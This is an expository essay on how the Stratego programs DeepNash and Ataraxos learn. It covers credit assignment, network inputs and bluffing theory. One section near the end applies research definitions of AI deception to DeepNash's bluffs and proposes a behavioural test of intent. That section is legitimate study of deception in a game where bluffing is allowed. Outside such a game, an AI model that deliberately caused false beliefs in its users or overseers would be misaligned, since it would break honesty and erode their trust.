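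Sokota and colleagues used two settings. For advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out than the network expected and which train the policy, λ is 0.5. For outcomes, which train the value function, λ is 0.8. The weights fall off quickly:

| Player's own moves ahead | Weight at λ = 0.5 | Weight at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.2% |
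| 10 | 0.098% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.29% |

At 0.5, the estimate ten of the player's own moves ahead gets less than a thousandth of the weight, and that estimate and all later ones together get less than 0.2%. Capturing the Flag 600 moves after a sacrifice therefore has no measurable direct effect on whether Ataraxos learns to make that sacrifice.

Ataraxos trains after every 202 moves of play, 101 by each player, whether or not the games have finished. Its self-play games averaged roughly 1,280 moves, so only about one in six of these segments includes a game's final result.

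The information from the final result still reaches the opening, through the value function. Near the end of a game, the value function learns from real wins and losses. Positions a few moves earlier then learn from those improved estimates, and positions before them learn in turn. At λ = 0.8 the average reach is five of the player's own moves, so a game with 640 moves a side needs something like 130 links. (In practice training adjusts all the links at once, and a network that has learned that an exposed Marshal is a weakness can apply this to many stages of the game.)

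Through the same chain, the program can learn to make a sacrifice whose benefit arrives hundreds of moves later. Once the value function gives a rating of, say, +0.1 to positions where the player has lost a Major but located the enemy Marshal, making that sacrifice from an even position raises the estimated value by the player's next turn. The value function can learn this rating without seeing sacrifices, because ordinary battles often expose Marshals, and each of those games is evidence of how much knowing the Marshal's location helps.

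But the chain depends on accurate estimates. If the value function accounts only for the missing Major and rates the position at −0.15, training discourages the sacrifice, even in games that the player goes on to win. According to Schulman and colleagues, a λ below 1 introduces bias only where the value function is inaccurate. DeepNash's full returns would eventually expose such an error, whereas Ataraxos, with λ at 0.5, has to correct the value function first.

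Results from Fan and Farina, who also worked on Ataraxos, fit this account. They trained several algorithms on small games with different values of λ and measured exploitability exactly. On a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, standard PPO was much more exploitable with λ at 0 (0.220) than at 0.9 or above (0.120 to 0.126). MAPPO, a variant whose value function is given both players' information during training, was least exploitable at 0 (0.106, against 0.116 or 0.117). The pattern was the same in the other two games. Short-range estimates seem to work well only when the value function is good. These games last 18 steps at most, though, so the full return is much less noisy there than in Stratego.

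In Barrage, the eight-piece variant, Ataraxos used a λ of 0 for both purposes. It learned about each move only from the estimate for the player's next position, and it still beat leading human players. Barrage games are shorter, so the final result has to pass back through fewer estimates to reach the early moves.

Ataraxos learns its deployments, the decisions furthest from the end of the game, directly from the final result. DeepNash learns everything from the final result, but Ataraxos mostly does not learn its moves directly from it. Sokota and colleagues found that, for deployments, using the final result worked better than λ-returns. They remark that such a finding is unusual in reinforcement learning, although researchers have seen something similar when training language models to reason.

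Two other training choices affect which delayed payoffs Ataraxos can learn. The first is a filter that limits training to moves whose estimated advantage, positive or negative, is in the top quarter by size and is at least 0.01, or half a percentage point of winning chances. The quiet first step of a long manoeuvre often falls below that threshold, and then the network learns nothing from it. Even so, the filter made each training iteration about 2.5 times faster, and the program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger. Sokota and colleagues say the effect deserves further investigation.

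The other is the draw rule. In training, Ataraxos's games were drawn after 100 moves without a battle. This worked better than training with a limit of 200, even though Ataraxos later had to play under the 200-move limit. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the shorter limit discouraged dawdling, which gave Ataraxos better games to learn from. The rule doesn't limit how late a payoff can come, since any battle resets the count, but Ataraxos never practised a manoeuvre that needs more than 100 moves without a battle, about 50 by each side.

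### What DeepNash sees

At every step, DeepNash's network receives a new description of the game. It includes the player's own pieces, the public information about both sides, the last 40 moves, and two counters, one for the game's total length and one for moves since the last attack, that show how close the game is to a draw.

The public information is the piece-counting described earlier, in the form of a set of numbers that Perolat and colleagues call Pub. For each piece on the board and each type k, Pub gives the chance that the piece is of that type. If n(k) is the number of that player's pieces of type k that are still hidden, then

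- for a revealed piece, Pub(k) = 1 for its true type and 0 for every other type;
- for a hidden piece that has moved, Pub(k) = n(k) / (sum of n over the movable types), and 0 for Bomb and Flag;
- for a hidden piece that has never moved, Pub(k) = n(k) / (sum of n over all types).

When a battle reveals the Marshal, for example, n(Marshal) falls to 0, and so does every other piece's chance of being the Marshal.

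The formula for unmoved pieces is exact only until a hidden piece moves. In the earlier case of seven unmoved pieces that must be the Bombs and the Flag, each has a 6 in 7 chance of being a Bomb, but if all 40 pieces are still hidden, the formula gives 6 in 40. Pieces that have moved have a 0 for Bomb, so the network can correct for this by counting the others, but it has to learn to do so itself.

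DeepNash receives Pub for its own pieces as well as for the opponent's, so its input includes a record of what the opponent can know about its pieces. If DeepNash's General has moved but never fought, one part of the input identifies it as the General, and another shows that to the opponent it could be any of the movable types. After its first battle, both parts identify it as the General. The difference between the two parts shows what is still hidden from the opponent. The network can learn the value of keeping a piece hidden by comparing games in which the General was hidden with games in which it was exposed, without a model of the opponent's beliefs.

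Pub leaves out everything a player might infer from behaviour. A General that has chased a Colonel across the board has the same Pub values as one that has wandered up and down the edge, as long as neither has fought, though an attentive opponent would treat them very differently. Apart from where the pieces now stand, DeepNash's only evidence of such behaviour is the list of the last 40 moves, about 20 by each player, which is roughly a tenth of an average human game.

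Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little history for some judgements. For example, one of DeepNash's hidden pieces might run away from a known Captain on move 100, leading the opponent to conclude that it is weaker than a Captain, or is at least being played as if it were. By move 160, DeepNash no longer has any record of the retreat. If it then uses the same piece to chase a known Major, as if the piece were a Colonel, a human opponent may well remember the retreat and attack.

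Ataraxos has a similar window of 32 moves, but its input also includes permanent records. For each piece on the board, these show where it started, which types of enemy piece it has ever threatened or fled from, which it stood next to without attacking, and which pieces it has protected. Other entries show where and how captured pieces were lost. In total, the input has 487 grids, compared with DeepNash's 82. In the example above, the retreat from the Captain would still be in Ataraxos's input at move 160 and at the end of the game.

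The notes cover only what the programmers thought to include. Sokota and colleagues write that Ataraxos "accesses history through features rather than learning across time directly". They also tried networks that process the sequence of past positions. These made the separate belief model, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, much stronger for the same amount of computation, but for the network that chooses moves, the extra computation cancelled out the benefit.

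### Corrections added by hand

Before each move, DeepNash adjusts the output of its finished policy by first discarding unlikely moves, using the trimming described earlier, and then applying a few rules that its developers wrote by hand.

An eagerness setting pushes the program to make progress in the game. This kind of push is useful because there is no discount factor, so a win on move 1,500 is worth exactly as much as a win on move 300. Without it, shuffling pieces in a won position has no downside until the draw counters begin to run out.

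The memory heuristic makes up for some of the history that the 40-move window cuts off. Perolat and colleagues report that it helped DeepNash avoid "some types of inconsistent bluffing", which suggests that mistakes like the one with the retreating piece happened in practice.

The value bounds heuristic, which checks moves with a two-step lookahead, is the closest DeepNash comes to search. It affects fewer than 1.5% of turns, or fewer than three of DeepNash's 190 turns in a 380-move game. Nearly all of DeepNash's moves, including any bluffs and sacrifices among them, therefore come from the trained network without any lookahead.

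Neither the memory heuristic nor the value bounds heuristic significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against itself. The value bounds heuristic affects so few turns that detecting a benefit would take a great many games. Self-play is a poor test of the memory heuristic because the opponent is another copy of DeepNash with the same 40-move window. A human opponent can notice when a piece's behavior contradicts what it did 60 moves earlier, but the copy has no record of that move.

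During training, DeepNash learned to bluff against copies of itself that had no record of anything outside the window, apart from what Pub and the position preserve. A bluff had to be consistent for about 40 moves to fool them, and training gave DeepNash little incentive to keep it consistent for longer.

### No plan from one move to the next

DeepNash's network takes in the current description of the game, outputs move probabilities, and retains no information between moves. If two games lead to the same description, DeepNash will choose among the same moves with the same probabilities, whatever happened earlier in each game. Perolat and colleagues do mention the state of an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, in a passage on the training infrastructure. But the network they describe has no LSTM layer, and the mention may be left over from the IMPALA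 system, which did pass such a state around.

DeepNash chooses each move from the current position and the last 40 moves, with no record of what it intended on earlier turns. If it gave up a Major on move 60 to find the enemy Marshal, then by move 300 it has no record that it made a sacrifice or why. Its input shows that one Major is gone and that a certain enemy piece is the Marshal. If the network plays well from there, it does so because it has learned to play well when it knows where the Marshal is. It would play the same way if the opponent had revealed the Marshal by accident.

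This works because the information gained by a sacrifice usually stays visible. Once a piece is revealed, it stays revealed, so DeepNash can use the information on later turns without a record of the moves that revealed it. Bluffs are more fragile because they depend partly on what a piece's earlier moves led the opponent to believe about it. Once those moves drop out of the window, DeepNash can continue the bluff only if the current position happens to suggest the same moves.

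## Bluffing with hidden pieces

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave two reasons for bluffing. A player may want to seem strong when weak, or weak when strong, as Guazzini and Vilone recount in *Bluffing as a Rational Strategy in a Simple Poker-Like Game Model* (2013).

Poker players bluff for two reasons. The familiar one is that a heavy bet with a bad hand can make an opponent with a better hand fold. The less obvious one is that bluffing helps a player win more with good hands. Opponents learn to fold to a player who bets heavily only with good hands, so those hands win very little. If the player sometimes makes the same bet with a bad hand, opponents have to call some of the time.

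In Stratego, a player who chases a Colonel with a Scout makes a positive bluff, because a weak piece is moving as if it were strong. A player makes a negative bluff by moving the Marshal as if it were weak, hoping a Colonel will attack it. These match the two reasons imperfectly, because the Marshal can also draw an attack by chasing the Colonel openly, if the same player's Scouts chase often enough to make the opponent doubt that the pursuer is strong.

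The second reason also applies outside games. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) models a crisis between states. A strong state wants to look strong while it bargains, to get better terms, but would rather look weak if war breaks out, so that it can surprise its enemy. The owner of a hidden Marshal has a similar choice between scaring an opponent into retreat and tempting them to attack and lose.

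Game theory can explain bluffing, although many people once thought it depended on psychology. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn argued that poker clearly belonged to game theory, despite the common view that bluffing put it beyond mathematical treatment. A game much smaller than Stratego is enough to show why.

### A small game, worked through

Suppose Blue has a hidden piece near Red's Colonel, which Blue has already identified. The hidden piece is the Marshal with probability 0.2 and a Scout otherwise. Blue can hold back or chase the Colonel, and if Blue chases, Red can flee or fight. These are Blue's gains, in arbitrary units, and Red loses whatever Blue gains:

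| Blue's hidden piece | Blue holds back | Blue chases, Red flees | Blue chases, Red fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Scout | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The Marshal should always chase, since it gains at least 1 by chasing and nothing by holding back. The Scout's best choice depends on how Red plays.

Let q be the probability that the Scout chases. Then the Marshal's share of all chases is

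m = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

If Red flees, Blue gains 1. If Red fights, Blue gains on average 4m − (1 − m) = 5m − 1. Fighting and fleeing are equally good for Red when 5m − 1 = 1, which gives m = 0.4.

At equilibrium, Red must sometimes flee and sometimes fight. If Red always fled, every Scout would chase, and Red would do better to fight. If Red always fought, no Scout would chase, and Red would do better to flee. Red will only mix the two if they are equally good. Putting m = 0.4 into the first equation gives q = 0.375, so the Scout chases 37.5% of the time.

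Red's probability of fighting, f, follows in the same way. Blue gains (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f on average by chasing with a Scout. Blue is willing to mix chasing with holding back only if this is zero, so Red fights half the time. Blue then averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 with the Marshal and 0 with the Scout, or 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 overall.

If Blue never bluffed, Red would learn that every chasing piece was the Marshal and would always flee. Blue would gain 1 in a fifth of the games, an average of only 0.2. But too much bluffing is just as bad, because Red can learn that too:

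| How often the Scout chases | Red's best reply | Blue's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Flee | 0.20 |
| 20% | Flee | 0.36 |
| 37.5% | Either | 0.50 |
| 60% | Fight | 0.32 |
| 75% | Fight | 0.20 |
| Always | Fight | 0.00 |

Over 1,000 games at equilibrium, Blue has a Scout in 800 and bluffs in 300 of those. Red flees from 150 of the bluffs and fights the other 150, so the bluffs earn Blue nothing on average. Blue has the Marshal in the other 200 games. Because Blue sometimes bluffs, Red fights the Marshal in 100 of them. Blue earns 400 from those fights and 100 from the games in which Red flees, compared with a total of 200 if it never bluffed.

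So the whole benefit of bluffing comes in the games where Blue isn't bluffing. A bluff can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings no benefit later in the same game. More generally, Sokota and colleagues point out that in games with hidden information, the value of a decision depends partly on what the players would have done in other circumstances, such as with a different hidden piece.

### How training can sustain a bluff that earns nothing

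The result is a little puzzling for DeepNash. Its training evaluates a move by the outcome of the game in which it was made. A Scout's chase gets no credit for what the Marshal gains in a different game, so it isn't obvious why the Scout should keep chasing.

In the small game, the opponent adapts. Suppose the Scout starts bluffing only 20% of the time. The Marshal now makes 56% of all chases, so Red learns to flee more often. Once Red flees 70% of the time, a bluffing Scout gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in that same game, and training makes bluffing more common. If bluffing becomes too common, Red learns to flee less often and training makes bluffing less common. R-NaD's penalty should make the bluffing rate settle near 37.5% instead of cycling.

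Each of these corrections comes from rewards within single games. A program can therefore learn to bluff at the right rate without learning to accept a loss in one game to gain in another, even though its policy as a whole benefits from such trade-offs.

Guazzini and Vilone showed how simple such a learner can be. In their game, two players each put in a coin, draw one of 25 numbered cards, and simultaneously decide whether to call or fold. If both call, each adds another coin and the player with the higher card takes all four. If only one calls, the caller takes the two coins. The players learn only a calling probability for each card, which goes up after a win with that card and down after a loss. After 10,000 hands, they still sometimes called with the lowest card, which can win only if the other player folds.

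Guazzini and Vilone also conclude that whoever bluffs more usually wins, which was true between two learners of this simple kind but isn't a general rule. A player who called with every card would lose about 0.14 coins a hand to an opponent who folded the six lowest cards and called with the rest.

### What sets the rate of bluffing

A published poker formula gives a check on the small game. According to *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a player who appears to have the better hand with probability P, and who can raise by 1 when the pot is K, should bluff with probability

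1/(1 + K) × P/(1 − P)

and the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K). If K is 1 and P is 0.2, the player bluffs 12.5% of the time and the opponent calls half the time.

The small game becomes this poker game if Red loses 2 instead of 4 when it fights the Marshal. Red fights half the time in both versions, but the Scout can bluff three times as often in the original, at a rate of 1.5 × P/(1 − P). Because Red's loss is larger there, the Scout can bluff more before Red does better by fighting every time.

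The other factor is P, the chance that the piece really is the Marshal. In Barrage, the eight-piece variant, each side has six movable pieces, so before any battles a moving piece has a one in six chance of being the Marshal, compared with one in 33 in the full game. With the small game's payoffs, the other pieces could bluff 30% of the time in Barrage but only about 5% in full Stratego. Real payoffs would differ, but Sokota and colleagues also describe Barrage as requiring more bluffing.

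P falls to zero once the Marshal is revealed, so no other piece can pass for it. A player who reveals the Marshal to capture a Sergeant gives up those later bluffs as well as the Marshal's secrecy. Unlike the benefit of bluffing in the small game, this effect is delayed within a single game, and it could last for hundreds of moves.

The theory also suggests which pieces should bluff. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* explains that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker, the first player bets with high and low hands and holds back with middling ones, so the bluffs come from the worst hands. The player doesn't have to randomise, because the deal already makes the hands unpredictable. Norman shows that this solution no longer works if the player can choose among many sizes of bet, and offers another in which the player bluffs at random with low hands. In Stratego, Scouts are the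 natural pieces to bluff with because losing one matters little, whereas a Major that chases a Colonel risks a valuable piece.

### Three bluffs against human players

Perolat and colleagues give three examples of DeepNash bluffing in its games on Gravon, a website where people play Stratego. In two of them, DeepNash bluffed with a Scout.

In the first example, DeepNash used a hidden Scout to chase a piece it knew was the opponent's Colonel. According to DeepMind's announcement, DeepNash had already lost its only General, so the Marshal was the only piece it could still have that would capture a Colonel and survive. The opponent led the pursuing piece to a square beside their Spy and attacked it with the Spy. The attack would have captured a Marshal, the most powerful piece in the game, but the Spy lost to the Scout.

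The bluff worked as soon as the Spy attacked. DeepNash captured the Spy without losing a piece, although its Scout was revealed. If the opponent had attacked the Scout with the Colonel instead, DeepNash would have lost one of its least valuable pieces. Capturing the Spy also made DeepNash's Marshal much safer for the rest of the game, because no other movable piece can beat a Marshal.

The second example is a negative bluff with the Marshal. DeepNash moved its hidden Marshal, and the opponent attacked it with an already revealed Colonel and immediately lost the Colonel. Perolat and colleagues suggest that the opponent mistook the Marshal for a weaker piece, perhaps a Spy heading for the opponent's own Marshal.

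It isn't clear that DeepNash's Marshal was acting weak. Perolat and colleagues define a negative bluff as pretending to be a lower piece, but they also write that the opponent interpreted the movement as a positive bluff. So the Marshal may have been moving like a strong piece, and the opponent didn't believe it. The same thing happens in the small game when Red fights the Marshal. For this to work, DeepNash only needed an opponent who expected some bluffing.

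In the third example, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's Marshal, where it could easily pass for a Spy. A few steps later, DeepNash's Major captured a Lieutenant that had apparently become a target because the opponent was using it to deal with the supposed Spy. The capture won material and stopped the Lieutenant from taking the Scout and exposing the bluff.

This bluff doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the Scout was posing as a piece that ranks lower but is much more dangerous to a Marshal. It also achieved more than the other two bluffs. DeepNash gained a piece and kept the Scout's identity hidden, so it could potentially continue the bluff.

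All three bluffs won material quickly, one when the Spy attacked, one when the Colonel attacked, and one a few steps after the Scout approached. They show DeepNash using an opponent's uncertainty, but not accepting a loss that it makes up hundreds of moves later.

The first bluff shows some consistency over several turns. DeepNash chooses afresh on every turn, so a long chase is likely only if it has a high probability of continuing at each move. If that probability were 80%, a chase would last ten more moves only about 11% of the time. But DeepNash can see its recent moves, so it could learn to start chases rarely and then continue them reliably.

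### How much the examples prove

Perolat and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate DeepNash's ability to bluff, and they illustrate it well. They are much weaker evidence of how often DeepNash bluffs or how well its bluffs work on average. The three successful bluffs could be typical of the 50 games counted in the Gravon evaluation or the best moments from all of them, and the paper doesn't report how many bluffs failed.

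Frequency matters more in bluffing than in most skills. In the small game, a Scout that bluffs 37.5% of the time and one that always bluffs can produce the same successful example. Bluffing 37.5% of the time is part of an equilibrium strategy, but an opponent who understands that the Scout always bluffs can reduce Blue's gain to nothing. Human habits are not a reliable guide to the right rate, since Ataraxos makes some bluffs less often than people do and makes others that people consider too risky.

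The opponents' beliefs are also uncertain, because the published accounts infer them from moves. In the first example, the paper says the opponent believed the piece had "a high chance" of being the Marshal. The announcement is more definite, describing the player in a caption as "convinced". But the opponent could have had good reason to attack with the Spy even while thinking the piece was probably something else. If capturing the Marshal is worth three times as much as the Spy, the attack breaks even when the chance of finding the Marshal is 25%.

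A better test would compare how the same policy plays with different hidden pieces. Researchers could take the position in which the Scout chased the Colonel, replace the Scout with the Marshal without changing anything the opponent can see, and compare the probabilities of chasing. The small game predicts 100% for the Marshal and 37.5% for the Scout. Repeating this over thousands of positions would show whether the policy bluffs regularly, and whether the frequency changes sensibly as the Marshal becomes a more or less plausible explanation for the chase.

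Nobody can easily run this comparison on DeepNash, because its code no longer works. But Sokota and colleagues have published the code for Ataraxos, which plays better, so researchers could use that program instead.

### Unpredictable deployments

A player can mislead an opponent before the first move, because the opponent will look for familiar patterns in the deployment. According to Perolat and colleagues, DeepNash can generate billions of different deployments, which makes it hard for a human opponent to find patterns to exploit.

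Having billions of possible deployments does not by itself make a player hard to predict. A player who put the Flag and all six Bombs on the same seven squares in every game could still arrange the other 33 pieces in about 10^25 ways, but the positions of the Flag and Bombs would be entirely predictable. The useful measure is how well an opponent could guess where the Flag and the other important pieces are.

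DeepNash's deployments have recurring patterns. The Flag is nearly always in the back row, often with Bombs around it. The Marshal and the General tend to be on different sides of the board. The Spy is often fairly near the General or a Colonel, where it can threaten an enemy Marshal that comes to capture either piece. Miners are often in the back row, while Scouts are spread between the front and the back. Like strong human players, DeepNash seldom puts Bombs in the front row.

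Occasionally, DeepNash leaves the Flag without surrounding Bombs. This makes the endgame harder for an opponent, who can no longer assume that the Flag is behind Bombs, but it also lets any movable piece that reaches the Flag capture it. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked with DeepMind on the program, is among the experts who approve of taking this risk from time to time.

Leaving the Flag open can help in two ways. In the same game, the opponent may waste Miners on Bombs that protect nothing. In other games, where Bombs do protect the Flag, the opponent has to allow for the possibility that they don't. The second benefit resembles the small game, where the Scout's bluffs make the Marshal more profitable. At an exact equilibrium, a player who used both open and protected Flags would get the same average result from each, since otherwise the player would switch to the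 better one.

It is uncertain how often a strong player should do this. Perolat and colleagues say only that DeepNash does it "occasionally". Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos encloses its Flag in Bombs about two-thirds of the time, so the Flag is not fully enclosed in about one game in three. If both papers are describing the same thing, Ataraxos, the stronger program, probably takes this risk more often.

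Both programs' variety comes only partly from learning that unpredictability wins games. Ataraxos's training also directly rewards varied deployments, though this reward shrinks as training goes on, and some of DeepNash's variety may be left over from its random starting policy.

The games on Gravon did little to test whether DeepNash's deployments were too predictable. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents there didn't know they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed. They had no particular reason to study its deployments from one game to the next, so they might not have exploited even a rather predictable set.

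### Whether this is deception

Perolat and colleagues say that, for convenience, they describe DeepNash's behaviour as a human observer might naturally interpret it. So they do not mean the word "deception" as a finding about what happens inside the network, although they also write that one would expect the program to bluff "in order to deceive its opponent".

Bluffing in Stratego isn't lying by the standard definition, which Carson (1993) gives in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* as a deliberate false statement intended to deceive. Carson's example is a house seller who says $90,000 is the lowest price they will accept but would take $80,000. DeepNash makes no statements. When it moves a piece toward a Colonel, it isn't claiming that the piece is a Marshal, and both players know that the rules allow a Scout to make the same move.

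Deception is broader than lying, and researchers disagree about how much it requires. In their 2024 survey *AI Deception*, Peter Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a system can deceive without beliefs or intentions of its own if its behaviour regularly tends to mislead. Their examples include bluffing by the poker program Pluribus.

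DeepNash easily meets part of this definition, since its training rewarded winning and not giving opponents accurate beliefs. It probably meets the rest against human players if the published bluffs are part of a regular pattern, but that is an assumption without figures for how often such bluffs occur.

The requirement that a bluff create a false belief is harder to apply at an exact equilibrium. In the small game, Red knows how often Scouts chase. When a piece chases the Colonel, Red correctly raises the probability that it is the Marshal from 20% to 40%, because the Marshal makes 40% of all chases. If the piece is a Scout, the chase has moved Red's estimate away from the truth, but Red has made no mistake.

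Blue's choice raises the average probability that Red assigns to the piece's true identity from 0.68 to 0.76, partly because a piece that holds back must be a Scout. If Blue never bluffed, the average would rise to 1. Bluffing at the equilibrium rate therefore works mainly by withholding information that honest play would reveal. People who play against DeepNash don't know its probabilities, so they can also misjudge how likely a bluff is.

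Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues set a stricter standard in their 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. For them, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. They define belief and intention through behaviour, so a program can count as deceiving without a humanlike inner life. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and it causes an outcome intentionally if causing that outcome was a reason for its choice.

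DeepNash seems to easily meet the condition about its own belief. Its input identifies the chasing piece as a Scout, and there is no reason to think it plays as though the piece were a Marshal. Whether it intends to mislead is harder to establish. A chase might be common in DeepNash's policy because it misleads opponents, or because it drives the Colonel away from a useful square, which would be worth doing whatever the opponent believed.

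Researchers could partly separate these explanations by changing what the opponent knows. DeepNash's input records whether each of its own pieces has been revealed. If the policy often chased Colonels with hidden Scouts but stopped once the Scouts were revealed, the chase would depend on the opponent's ignorance. That would be good evidence for intention in this behavioural sense, though a full test would also have to show that the opponent's false belief made the chase worthwhile. The three published examples don't settle the question, because each shows only what DeepNash did when its piece was hidden.

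## Giving up material for information

All three published bluffs won material within a few moves. Perolat and colleagues also describe two positions that they explain by the value of information. In one, DeepNash had lost two strong pieces but still rated itself the likely winner. In the other, it passed up the chance to capture a Captain. DeepMind's announcement presents the first as a sacrifice.

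### What each side learns from a battle

A Stratego player who knows where the opponent's strong pieces are can attack the other pieces more safely, and keeping one's own strong pieces hidden makes the opponent's attacks riskier. A player can give up material for either advantage. Finding the enemy Marshal usually means losing a piece to it, while keeping a General hidden usually means passing up captures it could have made.

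Both costs come from the rule that a battle reveals both pieces:

| Result for the attacker | Material | Enemy pieces | The attacker's own secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Gains a piece | One fewer left to identify | The winning piece stays in play with its rank known |
| Tie | Each side loses an equal piece | One fewer left to identify | One fewer piece to hide |
| Loss | Loses a piece | The surviving piece's rank is known for the rest of the game | The lost piece has nothing left to hide |

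So the loser of a battle usually gains more information than the winner. The winner learns that one piece of the lost rank is gone, but that is worth much less than knowing exactly where a Marshal is. A player who loses several battles to strong pieces will know far more than the opponent, even if that wasn't the aim.

Strong players understood the value of giving up material for information long before DeepNash. In Delta's *Stratego, the art of war*, an interview from 2007, the world champion Vincent de Boer said that losing a piece is "a complete waste" for a player who forgets what it revealed. A player who remembers will probably profit from the loss later in the game.

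De Boer also described a game that came down to finding the Flag among seven remaining pieces. De Boer could reach any of them, but a wrong first guess would lose the game. A blind guess had a 1 in 7 chance of being right. Ruling out three pieces would raise that to 1 in 4, and ruling out five would raise it to 1 in 2. De Boer thought back to moves that had seemed odd, made an educated guess and won. DeepNash, which sees only the last 40 moves, might not have been able to look back far enough.

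This kind of judgement is awkward to program by hand. If a program scores positions with a formula, the programmer has to decide in advance what each secret is worth. Suppose capturing a Captain adds 10 points and exposing a General subtracts 15. The program will then never take a Captain with a hidden General, even when the enemy Marshal is gone and exposure carries little risk. If exposure subtracts only 5 points, the program will always take the Captain, even when the Marshal is nearby. De Boer had also worked on Stratego as a programmer, writing a program called Invincible for a master's thesis in 2007. Sokota and colleagues cite that thesis as an account of how top players play.

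DeepNash has no list of values for weighing pieces against information. Any such trade-offs are spread through its network, so the evidence for them has to come from its choices and value estimates.

### The lost Major and Colonel

The main example comes from early in a game against a human player. DeepNash had lost a Major (rank 7) and a Colonel (rank 8). Its opponent still had all seven pieces ranked 7 or above, but DeepNash had identified five of them: the Marshal, the General, one Colonel and two Majors. The opponent had not identified any of DeepNash's remaining pieces.

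DeepNash's value function gave this position 0.403. If draws are ignored, that is a (1 + 0.403) / 2 chance of winning, or about 70%.

Draws would lower that chance of winning. If one game in ten from this position ended in a draw, the same value would mean about 65% wins and 25% losses.

DeepNash went on to win, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because a program with an even chance would have won half the time.

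The knowledge could be very valuable if DeepNash still had its other high-ranking pieces, as the announcement implies. Only a Marshal or a Bomb can beat a General, and the enemy Marshal was known, so DeepNash's General could attack any hidden piece that had moved and be certain of winning. Its remaining Colonel could not lose such a battle either, and would at worst tie with the one enemy Colonel still hidden. Its Marshal had four known targets. The opponent had much less information, because any hidden piece that its known Colonel attacked might be the Marshal or the General.

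But 0.403 is an estimate for the whole position, including where the pieces stood and any lower-ranked pieces the opponent had lost, so it doesn't measure the value of the information alone. It also comes from games between copies of DeepNash, and another opponent might cope better with being so exposed. Players who faced Ataraxos noticed that it did unusually well, compared with people, when it had less information than its opponent.

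### "Lost" or "sacrificed"

The DeepNash paper says that the program "lost" the Major and the Colonel. In the announcement five months later, Perolat and colleagues write that it "sacrificed" these and other pieces and located the five strong enemy pieces "as a result", though they also use "lost" in the next paragraph.

Saying that DeepNash "sacrificed" material, rather than just "lost" it, implies that it accepted the loss to gain information. That claim would be evidence about delayed payoff, whereas the loss alone would not.

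Each battle in Stratego reveals only one enemy piece, so losing the Major and the Colonel can account for at most two of the five discoveries. Neither loss can have revealed an enemy Major, because a Major loses to a Colonel and ties with another Major, and the opponent had lost no Majors. DeepNash must have lost at least three other pieces to find the rest. If those were Scouts, it gave up very little material to locate most of the opponent's strong pieces.

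Two Bombs could even have destroyed the Major and the Colonel. DeepNash would then have learned where those Bombs were, and would have found all five strong pieces by losing weaker ones.

A sacrifice is a move that is expected to lose material, chosen for some other gain even though a safer move was available. A gamble has an acceptable expected result but may turn out badly. The two can look identical afterwards, so the way to distinguish them is by the odds before the move.

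If all 40 enemy pieces are still hidden and every arrangement is equally likely, the odds follow from counting pieces:

| Attack | Wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel on a piece that has moved | 29 of 33 (88%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Major on a piece that has moved | 26 of 33 (79%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Colonel on a piece that has never moved | 30 of 40 (75%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
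| Major on a piece that has never moved | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A Colonel attacking a piece that has moved can lose only to the Marshal or the General, but a piece that has never moved could also be one of the six Bombs.

Whether these attacks gain material on average depends on what the captured pieces are worth. If an average capture is worth a fifth of a Colonel, then in 33 attacks on pieces that have moved, a Colonel would make 29 captures worth 5.8 Colonels in total. It would lose two Colonels' worth of material, and the two ties would cancel out. Each attack would gain 0.12 of a Colonel on average, so an attack of this kind would be a good gamble even if it happened to hit the General.

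Under the same assumption, a Colonel attacking pieces that have never moved would lose an average of about 0.06 of a Colonel per attack, leaving aside the Flag. In 40 attacks, it would make 29 ordinary captures, again worth 5.8 Colonels, but be lost eight times. It would also capture the Flag once, which would end the game, but players seldom leave the Flag where a Colonel can reach it early on. An early attack on an unmoved piece could therefore be a small sacrifice. The published accounts don't specify whether DeepNash's Colonel attacked a piece that had moved.

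They don't show whether DeepNash attacked at all. The opponent may have attacked first, or DeepNash's Colonel may have captured a piece, revealed itself by doing so, and then fallen to the General. In the second case, DeepNash would have given up secrecy for material, which is nearly the opposite of giving up material for information.

### How far the odds can be trusted

These odds would apply if every arrangement of the hidden pieces were equally likely, but real opponents don't arrange or move their pieces at random. A piece's past moves are evidence of its rank, and an opponent may leave a General within reach as bait.

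A little evidence of this kind would turn the gamble into a sacrifice. If a capture is worth a fifth of a Colonel, the Colonel's attack breaks even when it wins five times for every loss. Based on the piece counts alone, it wins 14.5 times for every loss. But if the target has behaved in a way that is three times as common among Marshals and Generals as among weaker pieces, the attack loses material on average. DeepNash may have had evidence at least that strong or none at all.

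The order of events also matters. Once DeepNash has identified the enemy Marshal and General, no hidden piece that has moved can beat its Colonel. If it lost the Colonel after that, the Colonel must have fallen to a Bomb or to a piece DeepNash had already identified, and it would have learned nothing new about the opponent's strongest pieces.

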